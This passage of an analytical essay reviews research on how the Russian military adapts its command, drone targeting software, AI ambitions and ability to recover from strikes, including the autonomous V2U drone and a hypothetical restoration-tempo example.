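Crews used to do this with manual orientation and voice reports. Bondar writes that the software has cut the time from detection to impact from hours to a few minutes. Newer versions of Groza also let units reserve radio frequencies and plan drone routes, because Russian units had been competing for frequencies and jamming their own side. The demand for such tools is easy to understand if Colonel Sergey Ishtuganov, deputy head of Russia's Unmanned Systems Forces, is right that drones carry out up to 80 per cent of all fire missions. (He does have an interest in a high figure.)

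For the most part, this supports McDermott's 2026 article. Glaz and Groza do the arithmetic and pass on coordinates. A person still has to judge whether a target is worth a shell, and the software does not help an infantry company that has lost its sergeants and must take the next village. McDermott had written that an army can shorten the time from sensor to weapon and still keep its rigid decision-making. Bondar documents the shorter times well, but her study has much less on how Russian officers treat their subordinates.

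The same software weakens his 2025 claim that Russia has not changed conceptually. Civilian and volunteer developers created many of these tools, and the army adopted the ones that worked. It now teaches Glaz and Groza at an artillery academy, and a drone school includes them in a ten-day course. A wholly centralised army would be unlikely to adopt ideas from below in this way. Bondar thinks Russia's strength lies in scaling up what works, and central control may even help with that. A drone team, a fire direction officer and a battery could also presumably keep working if they lost contact with brigade headquarters, so this part of the force looks less tightly coupled than the columns of 2022.

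### Back under central control?

The Defence Ministry is also trying to bring these tools together. In August 2025 the defence minister, Andrei Belousov, announced Svod, a system meant to give tactical units a shared picture of the battlefield, with field trials due that autumn. According to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Is Rolling Out an AI Command System Called “Svod”* (2026), a Ukrainian report on a *Forbes* analysis, Svod should compensate for rigid top-down command and slow decisions. By McDermott's reasoning, software cannot fix those faults, and giving headquarters a better view could make command even more rigid and top-down. Bondar leaves the question open and would judge Svod by whether Russian units decide faster and coordinate better under pressure, whatever the ministry announces.

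A second project is harder to reconcile with McDermott's argument. In 2025 the military began collecting drone video in a database and linking each recording to the pilot's personal number, which Bondar says leaves no opportunity to falsify results. Exaggerated reports were one of the faults Svechin saw in 1915, so the database may ease part of the command problem. But it covers only strikes and pilots' skills, and a unit can score well on both while close to exhaustion. Much of what outsiders know about the database comes from a ministry video that Bondar considers most likely part propaganda.

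### Where AI has got furthest

Bondar cites Russian assessments that rate military AI on a nine-point scale of technological readiness, where 9 means proven in use. Software that recognises images and other sensor signals scores between 6 and 9, while software that handles text scores between 1 and 3. The Russian military is therefore much closer to having AI that finds targets than AI that helps with orders, reports and plans. Yet commanders spend more than 55 per cent of their planning time drafting, presenting and approving documents. This is the best support for McDermott in the study, since the technology has advanced least where commanders most need help.

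Russia's plans for AI in command remain ambitious and close to the design in the 2020 study. They include software that forecasts losses and suggests courses of action to the commander. The forecasts would still depend on the quality of the reports units send in.

NATO's centre of excellence for command and control (NATO C2COE) is more worried. In a March 2026 article that cites Bondar's study, it urges land forces to prepare for "Russian advantages accelerated by digitalization and AI". McDermott's argument is no reason to dismiss this warning, because a badly commanded army is still dangerous if it can hit what it sees within minutes.

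In a companion study from April, Bondar (2026) concludes that Russia has likely used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat, a development largely outside McDermott's argument. Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted V2Us found no parts for an operator's control link, but enough computing power to run software that recognises objects and makes decisions. The drones chose targets independently and seemed to coordinate by visual markings. They are an early form of the robot groups that Colonel General Zarudnitskiy forecast in 2021.

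A V2U has no last mile in McDermott's sense, because no tired soldier has to carry out the order. But it also has no control link, so nobody can correct the order after launch, and Russia has kept using the drone despite civilian casualties. An officer who launches one based on outdated information about the battlefield makes the same mistake as Svechin's headquarters, and there is no regimental commander in the field to notice it.

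## Late 2026: Russian military writers and the capacity to recover

In August 2026 McDermott asked whether army units could keep operating when their network degrades. He took up that problem the following month in a guest commentary for RUSI, *Russia's Most Dangerous Military Adaptation Is Recovery*. It opens with the commander of Russia's 76th Guards Air Assault Division telling Vladimir Putin that his division was fighting "virtually without interruption" while some of its battalions trained and restored their combat readiness. McDermott treats the claim as Kremlin messaging, but he is interested that the commander described restoration as something a division does while still fighting.

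Western analysts have written a good deal about how Russia rebuilds its army over the longer term. McDermott thinks they have neglected the first hours and days after a successful strike, before the attacker has turned the damage into a wider defeat.

### The argument for restoration tempo

McDermott starts from the paradox that linking sensors, headquarters and weapons makes a force faster and more lethal, the original case for network-centric warfare, but also makes each part depend on the links. An enemy can then cut the links instead of destroying the parts. Western militaries have spent decades learning to find and hit the critical points in such systems, hoping that local failures will spread and paralyse the whole force.

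Russia's experience in Ukraine complicates this. Its forces have lost headquarters, communications and supplies but carried on by dispersing, rerouting and finding substitutes, often with heavy losses. If one headquarters is destroyed, another may take over. Its staff may know less and decide more slowly, but McDermott points out that "degraded command capable of generating usable orders is still command". Similarly, an army that has lost its best targeting system may make do with a poorer mix of drones, observers and locally controlled weapons.

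He therefore proposes to measure restoration tempo, the time a damaged military system needs to regain enough function to act with purpose, even if it doesn't return to its old form or efficiency. A lower tempo therefore means a faster recovery.

NATO should therefore judge a strike by how long the targeted function stays unavailable. Suppose NATO uses scarce missiles, intelligence and electronic warfare (EW) to disable a Russian command function for 48 hours. The attack's value depends on what NATO does, and what Russia restores, in those hours. NATO can hit the same arrangement again if Russia rebuilds it. But if Russia spreads out its sensors and hands authority to other officers, NATO has to find new targets to repeat the effect, and may spend far more on each attack than Russia spends on the workaround.

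McDermott wants intelligence officers to track when command, targeting and supply reappear, and in what form. He also wants more realistic exercises, in which the troops playing the Russian side lose some functions and improvise replacements, instead of fighting on unchanged or disappearing once their losses reach a set level.

### An example with invented numbers

Two hypothetical armies can each direct ten artillery strikes an hour until an enemy knocks out both command systems at the same moment. The efficient army depends on a single excellent system, so it directs no strikes for 48 hours and then returns to full strength. The cruder army directs none for 12 hours, then recovers half its capacity with a spare command post and older radios, and stays at that level.

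| Time since the attack | Total strikes, efficient army | Total strikes, cruder army |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 0 | 0 |
| 24 hours | 0 | 60 |
| 48 hours | 0 | 180 |
| 84 hours | 360 | 360 |

The efficient army takes three and a half days to catch up. If the attacker needs 24 hours to get a brigade across a river, it can cross in front of the efficient army without facing any directed fire, but it would face 60 strikes from the cruder army in the second half of the crossing. To silence the cruder army for the full 48 hours, the attacker would need four attacks instead of one, assuming each gained another 12 hours, and it might have to locate a new command post every time.

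All this assumes that recovering half the old function is enough. If stopping the crossing takes eight strikes an hour, the cruder army never recovers enough to stop it, while the efficient one does after 48 hours. A damaged system's restoration tempo therefore depends on the task.

### What the Russian sources show

McDermott's earliest source is Major General Vasiliy Burenok, who headed the Defence Ministry's 46th Central Research Institute in 2010. That year, Burenok listed recoverability (*vosstanavlivaemost*) among the qualities a future networked force would need. By this he meant the capacity to keep functioning, or to restore combat capability, after enemy action. At least one senior Russian researcher had therefore seen the problem twelve years before the invasion, though this is not evidence that the army acted on it.

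McDermott was already reading Burenok at the time, but for a different idea. In *Russian Perspective on Network-Centric Warfare* (2011), he discussed an April 2010 article in which Burenok wrote that the point of such warfare was "acting faster than the enemy". Burenok also observed that China, which could not soon match the American network, had chosen to prepare attacks on command posts, communications hubs and satellites. Russian writers were thus discussing the vulnerability of networks from early on.

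The most detailed source is *On the Question of Combat Stability of the Control System* (Ryzhov and Vdovenko, 2025), an article by two specialists at the General Staff's academy. They argue that Russian theorists have thought too narrowly about protecting individual command posts and equipment. They propose a broader concept adapted from naval theory, "combat stability", which is a command system's ability to carry out its functions despite partial losses. They write that drones, long-range precision weapons and sabotage teams now threaten command posts and even the places where staff officers rest, so a headquarters must be able to work despite casualties among its staff.

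McDermott summarizes Ryzhov and Vdovenko as saying that the system must preserve its command functions or restore them rapidly under attack. This is fair, but they put much more weight on preserving than on restoring. Of the 25 or so measures they list, only about three deal directly with recovery: coping with the effects of disrupted command, replacing lost staff and replacing lost equipment. Another three create reserves, such as spare command posts and trained spare officers. Most of the others are meant to prevent damage, for instance through camouflage, frequent moves and dummy command posts.

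Ryzhov and Vdovenko note that existing military reference works already define survivability as the ability to preserve fighting capacity or restore it quickly. They don't describe any particular attack on a headquarters or give recovery times. Three years into the war, they say Russia still has to create a fundamental theory of combat stability, and they offer their definitions and list of measures as a first step.

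Vdovenko later proposed making combat stability a distinct field of officers' education and including it in additional training. According to McDermott, a research group at the academy had worked on it since 2022. The proposal suggests that some theorists want to pass on what the army has learned, but also that the academy did not yet teach combat stability as a separate subject.

McDermott's fourth source is Colonel General Vasiliy Trushin, a deputy chief of the General Staff who chairs the armed forces' Military-Scientific Committee. In 2025 Trushin highlighted ways to preserve combat capability under heavy fire and keep command systems working. He also described how the military uses battlefield experience in its theory, training and plans for future forces. His account shows interest near the top of the General Staff, but offers little information on how well the methods work.

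McDermott recognises these limits. He says that Vdovenko's proposal is not evidence of a mature capability across the force. He writes of his sources as a whole, "None of this demonstrates that Russia has solved recovery." He also acknowledges that US doctrine has a concept similar to the Russian one of restoring combat capability. The title of the commentary is bolder than its text, which says only that recovery "may" be Russia's most dangerous adaptation.

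### The missing measurements

McDermott gives no measured restoration time for any Russian headquarters, strike system or supply route, and his 48-hour figure is hypothetical. His general claim that Russian forces have repeatedly worked around disruption is believable, because the campaign has continued. But a campaign can also continue while a damaged headquarters stays useless for weeks, if other units take over or the enemy is unable to attack.

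To test the idea, researchers would need the date and hour of many Ukrainian strikes on headquarters, and a record of what the units under them did next. Useful signs would include:

- the time until intercepted orders resumed;
- the daily number of artillery missions and drone flights, compared with the week before;
- the time until supplies moved through another depot.

Comparison with neighbouring units whose headquarters were not attacked would show how much of any drop was an ordinary lull. If Russia has adapted, recovery from similar damage should take less time in 2026 than in 2022. Researchers would also have to decide in advance what counts as "sufficient" function, or any shell fired after a strike could be counted as recovery. The two armies presumably hold much of this information, and both have good reason to keep it secret.

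McDermott also advised observers of Tsentr-2026, a Russian strategic exercise planned for September and October, to watch for rehearsals of restoration after disruption as well as for new equipment. In 2020 he and Charles Bartles had noticed that Russia's big exercises did not seem to rehearse attacks on command networks. A change would therefore be meaningful, though an exercise gives only weak evidence about recovery under real fire.

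Even good data from Ukraine might not apply to a war with NATO. Along a fairly static front, a headquarters may have two days to recover because the enemy can't exploit the gap. An opponent able to attack at once from the air and on the ground might not give it that long.

### Can a rigid army recover?

Two months before McDermott's commentary, Fabrizio Minniti and Giangiuseppe Pili described a less flexible Russian army in the RUSI article on selective adaptation. They accept that its tactics and technology have changed quickly. Its drones and long-range weapons now strike roads, railways and bridges up to 100 kilometres behind the front. But command has changed far less, because the Kremlin sees initiative at lower levels as a potential threat and rewards senior officers for compliance. Russia can therefore find and hit more targets than its headquarters can sensibly rank or coordinate,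 and local successes seldom lead to larger ones.

Minniti and Pili add two problems that directly affect recovery. Russia lacks professional sergeants with the authority to hold a unit together when it loses its commander, and its officers tailor their reports to please their superiors.

McDermott agrees with "recent RUSI analysis" that organisational change, especially in command and control (C2), lags behind tactics and technology. He doesn't name the analysis, but he may mean Minniti and Pili's, which fits the description. He argues, however, that Russia does not need to solve every institutional weakness before restoration tempo begins to matter.

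That is right but incomplete. A slow, rigid headquarters that resumes work in 12 hours causes more trouble than one that stays out of action. Similarly, Minniti and Pili themselves say that a system which accepts inefficiency in exchange for political control can keep fighting where a more optimised force could not.

Still, some of the weaknesses they describe would slow recovery. When a headquarters is destroyed, somebody has to take over, perhaps without permission, and an army that punishes unauthorised initiative discourages officers from doing so. Ryzhov and Vdovenko would prepare for the loss of a headquarters with reserve staffs, spare command posts and officers who can do each other's jobs. A centralised army can drill all of these, but it would probably recover well only from the losses its planners had foreseen. False reports add another risk, because a general who wrongly believes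 that a battalion has recovered may send it back into battle. Statements such as the division commander's assurance to Putin in August need checking for this reason.

*Beyond Lessons Learned*, a 2026 paper from the Egmont Institute in Brussels, may help reconcile the two views. It describes a hybrid learning system in which the Defence Ministry's researchers work alongside volunteers, veterans, private developers and military bloggers. The system fails at a "political ceiling", above which Russia cannot correct its strategy. Moving a command post or rerouting supplies falls well below that ceiling, but giving junior officers lasting freedom to act may not.

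### What Russian writers expect from AI and drones

In the recovery commentary, McDermott discusses drones briefly, as parts of an improvised strike system, and does not mention artificial intelligence. Ryzhov and Vdovenko discuss drones mainly as a threat to command posts. Other analysts cover the broader Russian lessons on drones and artificial intelligence.

In August 2025 Petersen, Schwartz and Rosa-Hernandez published a study for CNA, an American research organisation, based mainly on leading Russian military journals. They found that most Russian military thinkers believe the war has confirmed their pre-war views. These writers blame Russia's failures on poor planning, poor execution of sound concepts and unexpectedly large Western support for Ukraine. They look for solutions in AI, better uncrewed systems and new tactics. Petersen and colleagues call this "a peculiar mixture of confirmation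 bias and technological fetishism".

The best example is the "transparent battlefield", the Russian writers' term for a front where sensors are everywhere and troops cannot gather for an attack without being seen and hit. Most of these writers conclude that the army should be larger and should suppress the enemy's sensors and weapons so that Russian tanks can manoeuvre again, although the natural conclusion would be that rapid armoured breakthroughs are no longer practical. Air power theorists likewise want a bigger force and more advanced technology, but have few new ideas about destroying air defences, despite Russia's failure to control the sky over Ukraine.

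McDermott and Bartles had also defended Russian doctrine in 2022, but McDermott was criticising it by 2025. According to Petersen and colleagues, most Russian writers had not made the same change.

Petersen and colleagues say that Russian thinkers have not embraced attritional war. This seems to conflict with the findings of Minniti and Pili, who see a turn towards attrition in Zapad 2025, a Russian exercise with an official strength of about 13,000. Both can be right, since an army may be forced to fight a war of attrition while its theorists plan to avoid one next time. The two studies agree on the importance of the initial period of war. Minniti and Pili say the exercise emphasised deep strikes on command posts, airbases and supplies, and Petersen and colleagues find that the opening phase remains central to Russian plans for a war with NATO.

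Kateryna Bondar's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026), the study that examined the V2U drone, draws on policy documents, official statements, Telegram channels and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers. It shows more about what officials want and engineers build than about what military theorists think. Bondar finds that Russian developers adapt foreign models that anyone can download, such as Llama and DeepSeek, and build narrow functions into drones and battlefield software. She also finds that Russia is not trying to compete with the United States or China in the most advanced AI. The focus on narrow functions matches an earlier emphasis in Russian academic writing, where CNAS (2024), an American think tank, found particular interest in AI for drones, data analysis and decision aids.

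One of Bondar's cases shows how wide the gap can be between a plan for recovery and the equipment available. In 2021 the drone maker Kronshtadt presented Grom, an uncrewed combat aircraft meant to direct up to ten small drones. The drones' software was supposed to let them recover from losses by reassigning tasks, choosing a new leader when necessary and filling in for one another. In 2023 the company announced that it would develop swarm software with a partner, but in 2024 it showed only a revised airframe. Bondar found no evidence that anyone had used such a swarm in combat, and by August 2025 industry observers thought Kronshtadt was heading for bankruptcy.

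Simpler projects got further. The Molniya drone and much of Russia's battlefield software began with civilian engineers and volunteers, and the state backed them after they proved effective at the front. Private drone schools revise their courses quickly and put operators in direct contact with engineers. Bondar presents this as a way to innovate, but it should also help with recovery, because a unit can replace a cheap drone and a quickly trained crew more easily than a rare aircraft and its specialists.

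The V2U avoids McDermott's network paradox in a different way. It has no control link to jam, so it can keep flying even after an enemy destroys the headquarters that launched it. In the commentary, McDermott treats recovery as restoring or replacing connections and does not discuss how autonomy removes the need for some of them.

It also makes the drones more dependent on their onboard electronics. Investigators have identified 705 AI-related components in Russian uncrewed systems, and Bondar reports that US companies account for 57 per cent of the processors and 69 per cent of the memory. Russia wants to replace foreign parts with domestic ones and to build about 130,000 drones a year by 2030. If sanctions ever cut off the supply of American chips, Russia would probably need years to restore it, far longer than the hours and days McDermott proposes to measure.
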